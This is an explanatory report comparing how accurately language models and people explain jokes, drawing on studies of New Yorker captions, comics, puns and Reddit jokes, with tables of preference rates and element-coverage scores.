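# How reliable are language models' explanations of jokes, compared with people's?

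## What must an explanation of a joke get right?

Joke explanation is the task of saying, in ordinary prose, why a joke is funny. Researchers set it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, partly to find out how well the models understand what they read. A model nearly always answers with a few well-formed sentences. Many of these explanations are right. Others credit the joke to the wrong word, invent a reference, or talk about absurdity and surprise without ever reaching the point. People who explain jokes make mistakes too, so the interesting question is how the two compare, and comparing them takes some standard of what a right explanation contains. (Research papers often call such an explanation a "rationale". The two words mean the same thing.)

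### Incongruity and resolution

Most work on jokes and language models uses one family of theories, in which something in the joke fails to fit and the listener finds a way to make it fit. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of the field, attributes this choice to a practical problem with rival theories, which trace laughter to a feeling of superiority or to the release of tension. Because these theories describe an experience, they are hard to turn into statements about a text.

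The psychologist Jerry Suls gave the idea a step-by-step form in 1972. *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory* (Ritchie, 1999) reconstructs his model, in which a listener keeps predicting how the text will continue. While the predictions hold, nothing funny happens. If the ending breaks them (the incongruity), the listener searches for a "cognitive rule", which may be a definition, a piece of logic or a fact of experience, that lets the ending follow from what came before (the resolution). The listener laughs on finding a rule and is puzzled otherwise. In one of Suls's examples, a jury finds O'Riley not guilty of armed robbery. "Wonderful," says O'Riley, "does that mean I can keep the money?" We expect an acquitted man to ask whether he can go home. O'Riley's question makes sense once we see that he did take the money and has just admitted it.

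The linguist Victor Raskin worked instead with "scripts", bundles of knowledge about a familiar kind of situation. Krikmann (2006), in *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour*, quotes Raskin's two conditions from 1985: the text must be compatible, fully or in part, with two scripts, and the scripts must be opposed. Raskin's favourite example is a patient who asks in a bronchial whisper whether the doctor is at home. "No," whispers the doctor's young and pretty wife. "Come right in." The whispering fits both a chest complaint and an affair, but only a lover has any reason to come in when the doctor is out. In 1991 Raskin and Salvatore Attardo built this opposition of scripts into a larger model that also includes a "logical mechanism", the playful or faulty reasoning in the joke. Attardo later held that every humorous text has both an incongruity and a resolution, and that the resolution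 need not be complete or realistic. From here on, "mechanism" will mean, more loosely, whatever makes a joke work, whether a double meaning, a sound-alike word, a broken expectation or an unstated reference.

Researchers still use this idea. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL to find what is out of place in a New Yorker cartoon and then work out how a caption makes sense of it. One cartoon shows a giant amoeba in an aeroplane seat, with the caption "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." The amoeba is the incongruity. The caption resolves it by having the speaker apply an airline's rule for large passengers to a microbe.

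All this is loose as a theory of humour, though. Ritchie points out that nobody has stated it precisely, and that an ordinary misunderstanding also involves a break and a repair, usually without anyone laughing. He also doubts Suls's account of O'Riley, since there is no evidence that listeners predict "Can I go now?" rather than, say, "Thank you". Aharoni, in *The Two Scripts Theory*, objects that Raskin's talk of scripts adds nothing to the older idea of incongruity.

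Specialists disagree about how people understand the riddle "Why did the cookie cry? Because its mother had been a wafer so long." Ritchie collects their analyses. Thomas Shultz held that listeners first take "wafer" as the biscuit and then discover "away for". William Pepicello and Robert Weisberg reported, from an informal study, that most people hear "away for" first. Mary Rothbart and Diana Pien counted three incongruities, one of them being that a cookie has a mother at all. These differences don't change the fact that "a wafer" and "away for" sound alike and that the joke needs both. An explanation has to get facts of this kind right. Someone who gives both readings has explained the riddle, whatever order they come in and whichever theory of humour is true.

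### The parts of a pun

Many tests use puns, partly because researchers can write down their structure more exactly than that of other jokes. *A good pun is its own reword* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) calls the word that appears in the text the *pun word* (w_p) and the word it brings to mind the *alternative word* (w_a). Each has a sense, S_p and S_a. These four elements make up the pun pair, ⟨w_p, w_a, S_p, S_a⟩, and other words in the sentence, the context words, support the two senses.

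In a homographic pun, the pun word and the alternative word are the same word with two meanings. In "Pick your friends, but not to pieces", *pick* first means "choose" and then, with "to pieces", means "criticise". A heterographic pun uses two words that sound alike but are spelled differently, and only the pun word appears in the text. Xu and colleagues give the example "Life is a puzzle, look here for the missing peace."

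| Part of the pun | In the "missing peace" joke |
|---|---|
| Pun word | peace |
| Alternative word | piece |
| Sense of the pun word | tranquillity, freedom from disputes |
| Sense of the alternative word | a separate part of a whole |
| Context words | "puzzle", which suggests a piece; "life", in which one might want peace |

"Piece" occurs nowhere in the line. A reader supplies it from the sound of "peace" and the mention of a puzzle, usually without noticing, and an explanation has to put it into words. Here is a correct one, close to the example that Xu and colleagues give:

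> "Peace" sounds like "piece". A puzzle makes us expect a missing piece, but the line has "peace", so life is missing tranquillity.

It names both words, both senses and the context that connects them. Now an invented explanation that reads about as well:

> The joke depends on the word "puzzle", which can mean a game with interlocking parts or a question that is hard to answer. We expect advice about the difficulty of life, but instead find ourselves looking for something as if it had fallen under the table.

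The explanation is wrong because the double meaning of "puzzle" isn't what makes the sentence a joke. If the last word is changed to "piece", "puzzle" keeps both meanings but the pun disappears. The explanation's wording doesn't reveal the error, since "puzzle" does have those two meanings and the explanation has the right structure, an expectation followed by a twist.

An empty explanation fails differently:

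> The humour comes from the playful and unexpected way the line treats a serious subject, which catches the reader off guard.

It contains no false statement and it names no mechanism. It would do just as well for O'Riley's acquittal.

Two standards separate these cases. An explanation is *accurate* if what it says is true of the joke, and *complete* if it states everything a reader needs to get it. The "puzzle" explanation is neither. The empty one is accurate but far from complete. An explanation in between might correctly say that "peace" means tranquillity and that the line is about how hard tranquillity is to find, but never mention "piece", so a reader who had missed the joke still wouldn't get it.

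### Getting the joke and finding it funny

A reader can understand the "missing peace" line without finding it funny. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on this difference. It separates the objective part of a joke, which is what someone has to notice to get it, from the subjective part, which is how an audience takes it, including whether it is funny. In one of its cartoons, a politician stands at a podium in a forest clearing while the animals look on, and the caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." To get it, a reader must know that people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and must see that the word here means both the insult and the animal. Each of these is a *required element*, a single fact that any correct explanation of the joke must state. Two people can disagree about whether the caption deserved to do well in a contest without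 either having misread it.

So only the objective part of an explanation can be right or wrong. If a model ends its explanation by calling the joke hilarious, a grader should ignore that opinion.

The line is easier to draw for some jokes than for others. A pun's required elements follow from the structure in the table, but for a cartoon or an anecdote somebody has to judge what they are. For the O'Riley joke, a sensible choice would be that his question reveals his guilt just after the jury has cleared him. Often a required fact lies outside the text, and someone who doesn't already know it can't work it out from the joke. Loakman and colleagues describe a joke about a couple doing a crossword, in which the wife's answers, read aloud in order, sound like "Never gonna give you up". An explanation has to mention the sound of the words, the Rick Astley song, and the internet prank of tricking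 people into hearing it. Another of their examples depends on the high euthanasia rates of the animal-welfare organisation PETA and on the film *Forrest Gump*.

### Plausible, correct, faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader and *correct* if it is true of the joke. It can be one without the other. The "puzzle" explanation is incorrect but might well satisfy someone reading quickly, while a clumsy sentence that names "peace" and "piece" is correct even if it convinces no one.

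A third property is *faithfulness*, which an explanation has if it reports how the model actually reached its answer. A model could explain the pun on "peace" and "piece" flawlessly because its training text contained the pun with an explanation attached. Its explanation would be correct but a poor guide to what had happened inside the model. Loakman and colleagues write that the act of explanation "provides valuable insight into the inner workings" of models. That is a claim about faithfulness, and testing it requires evidence about a model's internal processing, because comparing an explanation with a joke can't settle it. People's explanations raise the same difficulty, as the disagreement over what listeners hear first in "a wafer" shows. This report covers only plausibility and correctness.

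### How explaining jokes became a test

In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, wrote that it could give "high quality explanations for novel jokes not found on the web", and showed it explaining a joke about a whale. The prompt included two worked examples.

Google's researchers wrote the test jokes themselves, so PaLM could not have copied a published explanation. They acknowledged, in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it's great at analyzing them* (2022), that the jokes shared general premises such as wordplay with existing ones. The announcement was weak evidence because it showed only one joke with one good answer and didn't report how often the model failed.

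PaLM's ability to explain why a joke was funny nevertheless "shocked" Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as he told the journalist Ben Lazarus in 2023. By June 2025 he was treating the ability as proof, in a podcast remark that Loakman and colleagues quote: "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". Loakman and colleagues argue similarly that a model can score well by a statistical fluke when it only has to label a text as a joke or not a joke, but has almost no chance of producing a coherent analysis by accident. That seems right about coherence, but the "puzzle" explanation is coherent and still wrong, so the argument is convincing only once somebody has checked that the analysis fits the joke.

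Checking explanations at scale requires jokes with known answers. For puns, some of these came from a 2017 research competition whose entrants had to match pun words to their dictionary senses. A 2022 dataset called ExPUN added explanations by crowd workers. Xu and colleagues combined the two collections to test eight models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. A 2023 study compared models' explanations of captions from the New Yorker's cartoon contest with human ones, and HumorBench, a 2025 test by Narad and colleagues, also used captions from the contest. Other work in 2025 covered longer jokes and topical ones from Reddit.

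Studies of joke explanations mostly grade them in one of two ways. In a *preference test*, a judge sees two explanations of the same joke and picks the better one. In an *element check*, a judge marks whether the explanation states each required element. For a pun, the required elements are the two words and their two senses. In both methods, the judge can be a language model, called a *model judge*.

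The methods measure different things. The result of a preference test depends on whatever sways the judge, which may be correctness or a confident tone. An element check is tied more closely to the content of the joke, but it is better at catching omissions than inventions. An explanation that names "peace", "piece" and both their senses can still get full marks if it also includes a made-up allusion to a peace treaty.

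## Do readers prefer explanations written by people or by models?

For cartoons and comics, readers have mostly preferred the human explanation to the best model's. For puns, a language model acting as judge rated the explanations of the strongest 2024 models about as good as people's, and sometimes better. The jokes, the judges and the writers of the human explanations differed between these tests. Explanations by a researcher who spends months on them are harder to beat than those by a crowdworker, someone paid to do small online tasks.

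### Cartoons and comics

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) used 14 years of these contests to test whether a model could explain a good caption as well as a person could. They first tried to get the human explanations from crowdworkers, but several attempts gave unsatisfactory results. They also tried prompting GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, but too few of its explanations were correct.

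One of the researchers wrote the human explanations, with the rough guidance to "explain the joke as if to a friend who doesn't 'get it' yet". The team had picked 704 captions, one per cartoon. The writer understood 651 of them and explained each in about 60 words. The other 53, or 7.5%, were left out of the test. This slightly favored the human explanations, because the writer could skip captions they didn't understand, while the models had to explain every caption they were given.

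The language models in the main comparison worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, without seeing the drawings. Crowdworkers had described where each scene takes place, what it shows and what is odd about it, and had added links to relevant Wikipedia pages. The May 2023 version of GPT-4 received one such description, the caption, and five examples of captions with the researcher's explanations.

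Three crowdworkers then looked at the cartoon, the caption and two unlabelled explanations, and each chose the explanation they preferred. The researchers told them to favour complete explanations that included the necessary outside knowledge, and to watch for repetition, excessive length and objects that weren't in the picture. They couldn't declare a tie, and the majority choice won. The researchers would have counted a model as successful if the crowdworkers had shown no preference for the human explanations.

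Judges preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's for 67.7% of 130 captions, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. GPT-4's explanations still beat GPT-3's in 93% of cases when both models had five examples to work from. In an earlier round, human explanations won 87.8% of comparisons with a version of GPT-3 trained on the researcher's explanations.

Other comparisons suggest that the judges were responding to content. Hessel and colleagues trained T5 once with the description of the cartoon and once with the caption alone, and the judges chose the explanations from the version given the description 84.7% of the time. GPT-3's explanations shared slightly more wording with the human ones than GPT-4's did, but the judges still didn't prefer them.

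All three judges chose the human explanation in 39 of the 130 cases, usually because GPT-4 had misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cavemen in a hole watch another who has a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." The "modern architecture" is the cave, but GPT-4 thought it was the hole. The human writers could see the drawings, while GPT-4 had only a few sentences describing each one, so some of its losses may be due to unclear descriptions.

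All three judges preferred GPT-4's explanation in 8 cases. In 5 of them, the two explanations expressed the same idea, and GPT-4's was sometimes more formal, detailed or fluent. In the other 3, the human explanation had slight inaccuracies. In one of these, a man who has just been thrown from a bucking horse says into his phone, "Hi Hon. Can you meet me at the hospital in about ten minutes?" The researcher wrote that he was calling a friend, whereas GPT-4 correctly wrote that he was calling his spouse. The judges split two to one on the remaining 83 captions, so for most captions in the test, one changed vote would have reversed the result.

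An explanation can be inaccurate even when every judge prefers it. In another of the 8 cases, a man plants seedlings in his office cubicle and the caption is "The third quarter is going to be delicious." The human explanation took the ordinary office meaning of "delicious" to be juicy gossip, which is a stretch. GPT-4 connected the caption to quarterly profits, a better reading, but also said the man was planting invoices or financial documents, which aren't evident in the cartoon. All three judges preferred GPT-4's explanation, and Hessel and colleagues mostly agreed with them.

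A model can win a preference test even when both explanations miss the joke. In one cartoon, a boxer in gloves tries to play the piano, with the caption "I could have been a conductor", a play on Marlon Brando's line "I coulda been a contender" in *On the Waterfront*. The human explanation was about how hard it is to hit piano keys in boxing gloves, and GPT-3's was about Muhammad Ali. Neither mentioned the film, which the joke depends on, and GPT-3's won by two votes to one. The test counts this as a success for the model, but it is more useful to know that both explanations missed the reference.

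In a later test, *Humor in Pixels* (Ryan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) let the models see the pictures. The test used 70 comics, ten from each of seven series, including *Peanuts*, *Garfield* and *XKCD*. One person and six models explained each comic. Two participants chose the best of the seven explanations, and a third settled disagreements.

The human explanation won for 48 comics, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version) for 14, and the other five models for the remaining 8 combined. The human share, 68.6%, is close to the 67.7% for the New Yorker captions, but it is a stronger result because the human explanation had to beat six models' explanations at once. In the 62 comics won by either the human explanation or GPT-4o's, the human explanation won 77%.

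When people rated GPT-4o's explanations without comparing them to others, the average for relevance and coherence was 5.8 out of 7 across 350 comics. So an explanation can score well on its own and still lose to a human one in a direct comparison. Ryan and colleagues attribute the losses partly to GPT-4o's tendency to explain comics by their absurdity or unexpectedness, even when the joke lay elsewhere, while the person described how the words and pictures worked together. Many of these model explanations had almost no content, and others were wrong. For a comic in which a rocket is about to hit Santa Claus, GPT-4o wrote that Santa was hijacking the rocket.

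### Puns

The models did better on puns. Xu and colleagues took the human explanations from ExPUN, the crowdworkers' dataset, and where a pun had several, they used the longest, expecting it to be the most informative. GPT-4 judged pairs of explanations, one human and one from a model. It also received the pun and its two correct senses, and could answer that it wasn't sure which explanation was better.

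GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the eight models, often came close to or beat the crowdworkers in this comparison. All the models did worse on heterographic puns, which play on words that sound alike but are spelled differently. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88.3% of a sample, but it was closely related to one of the models it was judging.

Xu and colleagues also had three annotators run an element check on 200 puns, half of each kind. For homographic puns there was little to choose between the best model and people. GPT-4-Turbo named the word in 98% of cases and people in 95%, while people gave its second sense slightly more often, in 95% against 93%. The heterographic puns separated them more:

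| Who explained the heterographic pun | Pun word | Alternative word | Sense of pun word | Sense of alternative word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (ExPUN) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 93% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 96% | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95% | 84% | 94% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 91% | 55% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini-Pro | 89% | 42% | 83% | 42% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 69% | 11% | 47% | 13% |

Gemini-Pro found the pun word in 89 of 100 puns but found the alternative word, which the reader has to supply, in only 42. GPT-4-Turbo did much better, finding the alternative word in 7 fewer puns than people did, though with only 100 puns that difference is not very precise. The human explanations missed the alternative word in 3 puns and its sense in 7.

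People still did better on the facts that a heterographic pun depends on, even against models that could match or beat them in the judge's overall comparison. Xu and colleagues think the two best models benefited from the way models lay out their explanations.

### How a tidy layout can win

The models usually began by naming the pun word and the alternative word, then explained the two meanings in context. The crowdworkers wrote more casually and often left the reader to work out which word they meant.

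Sometimes the orderly explanation is also the better one. For "Actors are cast through their good and bad stages", the crowdworker wrote that a stage is a platform that actors act on, and that the line is about good and bad acting. The model's explanation gave two meanings of "stages", theatre platforms and phases of a career. It is more complete, and the layout may have helped, since a writer who starts with "the double meaning of" has to give two meanings.

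Xu and colleagues' other example is less favorable to the model. The pun is "Is that a pure rump roast? Nothing butt." The crowdworker explained that rump comes from the animal's butt and that the speaker is confirming that the meat is nothing but rump roast. This uses "nothing but" in the right sense, though it never points out that "butt" sounds like "but". The model's explanation looks more thorough. It named both words in its first sentence, but then wrongly described "but" as a conjunction that introduces a contrast. In "nothing but", the word means "except".

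The design of the test may have encouraged this layout. The prompt used to produce the models' explanations included six examples with reasons. One, for a joke about turnpikes taking their toll, gave the word "toll" and then its two meanings. The criteria in the judge's instructions were much the same, with the correct pun word followed by a detailed analysis of the meanings. The models' prompt therefore included an example of the kind of answer these criteria favored, while the crowdworkers had written their explanations earlier, for another dataset.

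A judge who prefers tidy explanations can choose a model's over a person's most of the time, even if the model is correct less often and the judge never mistakes a wrong explanation for a right one. Suppose that an explanation is correct if it names the pun's alternative word, and that people do this for 97 of 100 puns and a model for 90, as in the table. Suppose also that the model's explanation is always tidier, and that the judge picks the tidier explanation unless only one is correct, in which case the judge picks that one. The model then loses only when it is wrong and the person is right, which happens at most 10 times, so it wins at least 90 of the 100 comparisons.

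Real judges aren't so consistent, and human explanations are sometimes tidier. But when both explanations are usually right, something other than correctness decides most comparisons. In five of the New Yorker cases, for example, judges unanimously preferred GPT-4's explanation even though it gave the same idea as the human one.

Studies outside humour also find that form affects readers' judgements. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports that people gave higher ratings to longer explanations of why a system had recommended something. The correlation between word count and rating was 0.46 for people and 0.51 for model judges. The kind of explanation people liked most made statements about the user's tastes and the system's workings that could not have been correct, which shows that an explanation can please readers without being true. The correlation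 with length alone doesn't show that the raters were fooled, because longer explanations may contain more useful detail.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific passages with versions revised by a language model. They tended to prefer the revised versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though they chose the originals a substantial share of the time. If the same holds for explanations of jokes, a crowdworker's unedited explanation would be at a disadvantage because of its prose, whether or not the crowdworker understood the joke.

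### Who wrote the human explanation

The best evidence on how much the human writer matters comes from an older study that didn't involve jokes, *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021). It compared explanations by GPT-3 and by crowdworkers on two tasks. One was to justify the answer to a multiple-choice question about everyday life. The other was to explain why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

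The human explanations for the everyday questions came from two collections, CoS-E and ECQA. CoS-E was known for ungrammatical entries, and other researchers had made ECQA to address its problems. The explanations for the sentence task came from e-SNLI. For each collection, three crowdworkers judged each of 250 pairs of human and GPT-3 explanations, and could call a tie. The researchers running the comparison first prompted GPT-3 with examples from the same collection as the human explanations, and then with examples they had written carefully themselves.

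| Human explanations | Examples given to GPT-3 | Human preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | crowdworkers' | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| ECQA | crowdworkers' | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| e-SNLI | crowdworkers' | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| CoS-E | researchers' | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | researchers' | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | researchers' | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

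With the researchers' examples, GPT-3 won 78.9% of comparisons against CoS-E but only 45.7% against ECQA. The model and the 250 questions were the same, so the difference came from the human text. Better examples also raised GPT-3's share against e-SNLI from 24.8% to 40.7%. A single comparison could therefore suggest that GPT-3 explains things either better or worse than people do.

One question asks what results from applying for a job, and the answer is "being employed". The CoS-E explanation runs the answer and the question together. GPT-3 wrote that applying for a job can result in being employed, "which is a positive outcome". This is a complete sentence but gives the reader almost no information. All three judges preferred it to the CoS-E explanation, and two also preferred it to the ECQA explanation, which mentions the interview that comes between applying and being hired.

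In a separate round of ratings, raters scored GPT-3's explanations very highly for grammar and factual accuracy but found that they added less new information than those in ECQA or e-SNLI. Whether raters found an explanation acceptable overall correlated more strongly with its grammar (0.31) than with its factual accuracy (0.17) or whether it contained anything new (0.05). All three correlations are weak, and Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that no single quality explains people's preferences.

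The 2021 version of GPT-3 is long out of date, but the choice of human writers matters in the joke tests too. When the models did well on puns, they were being compared with crowdworkers. For the New Yorker captions, Hessel and colleagues compared GPT-4's explanations with a researcher's, because crowdworkers' attempts had been unsatisfactory. If they had used those attempts instead, GPT-4 would probably have won more than a third of the comparisons.

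Comparing the two studies can't settle this, because explaining cartoon captions and explaining puns are different tasks, and one study used human judges while the other used GPT-4. No published test seems to have compared one model's explanations with those of several kinds of human writer on the same jokes. Hessel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work and suggest that others compare how different people explain a joke.

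Researchers can also check the human explanations before using them. For *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of puns and other jokes, one author wrote all the explanations, and three students each scored 200 of them for accuracy and completeness. The students gave full marks or said what needed fixing, and fewer than 1% of the explanations needed minor changes. The study used them only as a reference for grading models. If readers preferred a model's explanations to human ones of this quality, that would be stronger evidence of the model's ability than a preference over unchecked explanations from crowdworkers.

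### Tests of newer models

*Humor in Pixels*, from September 2025, appears to be the most recent test of whether people prefer human or model explanations of humour. Most of the models it tested date from 2024. The newest, Google's Gemma 3 27B from 2025, is a fairly small open model, and its explanation won for only one comic. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of this kind with the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

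Newer studies of humour measure preferences between jokes rather than between explanations. *HumorGen* (2026) had three people make 180 blind choices between jokes about news headlines. Vural and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of two New Yorker captions the public had liked more. Their largest model was right 76.1% of the time, more often than people without special expertise. A model can pick the funnier caption without being able to say why it is funny, so neither result shows whether readers prefer explanations written by people or by models.

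Research on explanations has moved towards checking their content. In *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, a survey of work on memes, cartoons and comics, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish explanations that paraphrase a joke or describe its obvious features from those that identify the conflict, analogy or target that makes it work. They consider it a stronger test to check whether an explanation names the right mechanism and fits the evidence, usually by having a person or a model judge it against written criteria. This is closer to an element check than to a preference test, and the result depends less on who wrote the competing explanation.

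The older win rates are not good estimates for current models. Readers preferred the researcher's New Yorker explanations to GPT-3's in 87.8% of comparisons and to GPT-4's in 67.7%, and several generations of models have followed. A current model would quite likely beat crowdworkers' explanations of puns in a preference test, since the best models were already competitive in 2024. The outcome for cartoons is harder to guess, because GPT-4o clearly lost to one person's explanations even though it could see the comics.

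A fair repeat of the New Yorker test would need new captions and a human writer as careful as the first. Reusing the same 130 captions would give the most direct comparison, but Hessel and colleagues released their explanations publicly, so a newer model may have been trained on them.

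## How often do models' explanations cover what the joke depends on?

In a mid-2025 test on cartoon captions, the best model's explanations stated 87.5% of the facts a reader needed to get the joke, and several other models' explanations stated about 80%. Models from 2024, tested on a wider mix of jokes, explained simple puns best and were much less reliable on popular Reddit jokes. Both studies graded each explanation on its content, regardless of whether anyone preferred it to another. Few studies do this, and in September 2025 Loakman and colleagues still called humour explanation "critically understudied".

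### Eight models, 600 jokes

*Comparing Apples to Oranges*, by the same three researchers, covers the widest range of jokes. It uses 150 of each of four types:

- homographic puns, as when "croaked" means both speaking hoarsely and dying
- heterographic puns, as when someone who has swallowed food colouring feels they have "dyed a little inside"
- non-topical jokes from Reddit, which need only common knowledge, such as one comparing a girlfriend to the square root of −100 ("A solid 10, but also imaginary")
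- topical jokes from Reddit, which need knowledge of particular people or events, such as one in which new Teslas have no new car smell but do come "with an Elon Musk"

The puns came from the 2017 research competition on pun meanings. The Reddit jokes were among the most upvoted in the site's joke forum and dated from 2008 to 2019. All the models had training data from 2023 or later, so the topical jokes weren't too recent for them.

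The researchers tested a larger and a smaller version of four models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (70B and 8B), and Llama-based versions of DeepSeek-R1 in the same sizes. R1 dates from January 2025 and the others from 2024. Each model received the joke and a request to explain it in about 100 words.

One of the researchers, who has degrees in linguistics, scored all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5, separately for accuracy and completeness. On a sample, two outside raters reached the same pass-or-fail verdict 80.5% of the time. An accuracy score of 3 means the explanation has noticeable errors that may get in the reader's way, and a completeness score of 3 means it gives the central point but omits important details. The study counts an explanation as "good" if it scores at least 4 on both, which allows only a minor slip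 or a missing detail.

No model reliably gave good explanations of all four types of joke. GPT-4o did best overall and was the only model with a fairly high success rate on heterographic puns. Nearly all the models did best on homographic puns. Topical jokes were the hardest to explain, though GPT-4o explained them better than the other models did.

The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how much the type of joke and the size of the model affected the odds of a good explanation, meaning the number of good explanations for every poor one. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Heterographic puns have no coefficient, so they must be the baseline for the other types.

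| Change | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | A 50% success rate would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger version of a model instead of the smaller | 1.707 | 5.51 | 85% |
| Homographic pun instead of heterographic | 0.583 | 1.79 | 64% |
| Non-topical Reddit joke instead of heterographic pun | −0.511 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Topical Reddit joke instead of heterographic pun | −0.574 | 0.56 | 36% |

The 50% starting rate in the last column is only an example, since the real rate depends on the model. Model size mattered more than the type of joke. Switching from the smaller version of a model to the larger one multiplies the odds by 5.5, compared with about 3.2 for switching from a topical joke to a homographic pun.

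It also shows almost no difference between the two kinds of Reddit joke. The odds for topical jokes are only 6% lower than for non-topical ones, and with 1,200 explanations of each type, a gap that small could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that topical jokes were significantly harder than every other type, but these coefficients don't show that they were harder than non-topical ones. The evidence that both kinds were harder than puns is stronger. Model size and joke type together account for only a modest part of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.138), so a lot depends on the particular joke and model.

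The researchers think the models had probably seen most of the jokes before. When they checked a sample, the researchers found few existing explanations. However, ExPUN includes explanations for part of the same pun collection, so memory may have helped the models explain some of the puns.

### More left out than made up

Every model generally scored lower on completeness than on accuracy. The models more often left out something important than made something up.

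The rubric scores accuracy and completeness separately, so an explanation can fail on one but not the other. One that correctly names the word a pun depends on but omits its meanings could score 5 for accuracy and about 2 for completeness, while one that explains the whole joke but adds something false could score about 3 for accuracy and 5 for completeness. The lower completeness scores suggest that accurate but incomplete explanations were the more common of the two. This doesn't mean that invented claims were rare, because an explanation that gets the mechanism wrong loses marks on both scales. Explanations of heterographic puns in particular included false claims that two words sound alike.

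The limit of about 100 words doesn't seem to be the main reason for the omissions. The Gemini models wrote the shortest explanations and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini the longest, but the researchers saw no sign that brevity had lowered Gemini's scores. Refusals were also too rare to matter much, at about 1% of jokes.

This study has no human score to compare with the models' scores. Its human-written explanations can't provide one, because the researchers fixed the problems that student raters found in them, and because a different person scored the models' main results. Nobody knows how many of the 600 jokes an ordinary reader could explain well without help.

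### Cartoon captions, one fact at a time

HumorBench, the test by Narad and colleagues, checks whether an explanation includes the elements the joke depends on, instead of using the 0-to-5 scales. It has about 300 captioned cartoons from the New Yorker contest and the website Cartoonstock.com. All the contest captions had reached the final three. The models read a description of each cartoon instead of seeing it, and had to explain the joke in fewer than 200 words.

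The researchers began with 655 required elements. They had GPT-4o grade sample explanations against each element ten times, then rewrote or dropped the elements on which its grades kept changing. This left 499 elements, one to three per caption. The process made the scores more repeatable, but it may also have removed some subtle points that a grader could reasonably be unsure about.

GPT-4o then marked whether each model's explanation included each element. Its marking tended to be lenient, so Narad and colleagues treat the scores as upper bounds. They also identified the 100 elements that models missed most often.

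| Model | All 499 elements | The 100 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 87.5% | 59.85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 54.27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 80% | 52.44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 51.22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.63% |

These percentages are for individual elements, not whole explanations. If a joke has two required elements and a model states each one 87.5% of the time, independently of the other, it will state both only about 77% of the time. At 80% per element, it will state both 64% of the time. A model that misreads a joke will probably miss both elements, so the true share of complete explanations should be somewhat higher than these estimates.

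The grader was also instructed not to penalise extra details, so a model lost no marks for making them up. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* would have marked such an explanation down for accuracy. The 87.5% is therefore a poor measure of how often o3 said something false.

The low scores on the hardest elements are partly a result of how the researchers chose them. An element qualified because the tested models kept missing it, and none of the 100 had a pass rate above 60%. Any group of items picked this way will look difficult for the models that did the picking. Narad and colleagues highlight that no model got more than 60% of this subset, but that says less about the limits of models than it seems to. If o3 missed about 40 of these 100 elements and 62 of the full 499, it missed only about 22 of the other 399, which is a success rate of roughly 94%. (This is approximate, since the published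 scores aren't whole percentages, as they would be for 100 items graded once.)

Comparing models on the hard subset is more useful. DeepSeek-R1 beats DeepSeek-V3 by nearly 12 points there, compared with 7.6 on the full set.

Narad and colleagues also had o3 sort the elements by type to see what made some of them hard. Wordplay accounted for 24.4% of all elements but only 19.0% of the hard ones. For cultural references the shares were 19.0% and 17.7%, so they were no harder than average. This differs from the results for Reddit jokes, where the odds of success were considerably lower for jokes that weren't puns. The models in HumorBench were mostly newer and stronger, and its wordplay category doesn't separate the easier homographic puns from the harder heterographic ones.

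The models may have understood some of the hard elements without mentioning them. In one cartoon, a man sits on a giant egg, and a woman says she doesn't know how to tell him it isn't his. Only 27% of the models' explanations included the required element, which is that this should be obvious to him because humans don't lay eggs. A person might well leave that out too. Narad and colleagues write that several of the hard examples are easy for people, but they give no human scores, so we can't tell how often people would have stated these facts.

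### Larger and newer models

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* found that the larger model explained jokes better in all four pairs of models, most noticeably when the jokes were topical. The researchers suggest that larger models can store more of the rarely mentioned facts these jokes need. For one joke about the 2018 craze for eating laundry detergent pods, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 70B all found the reference, and their smaller versions all missed it.

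The pattern is similar on HumorBench, where o3-mini scored 32.93% on the hardest elements, a little over half of o3's score. When Ryan and colleagues had people rate explanations of comics, the two models with about 7 billion parameters also did significantly worse than the larger ones.

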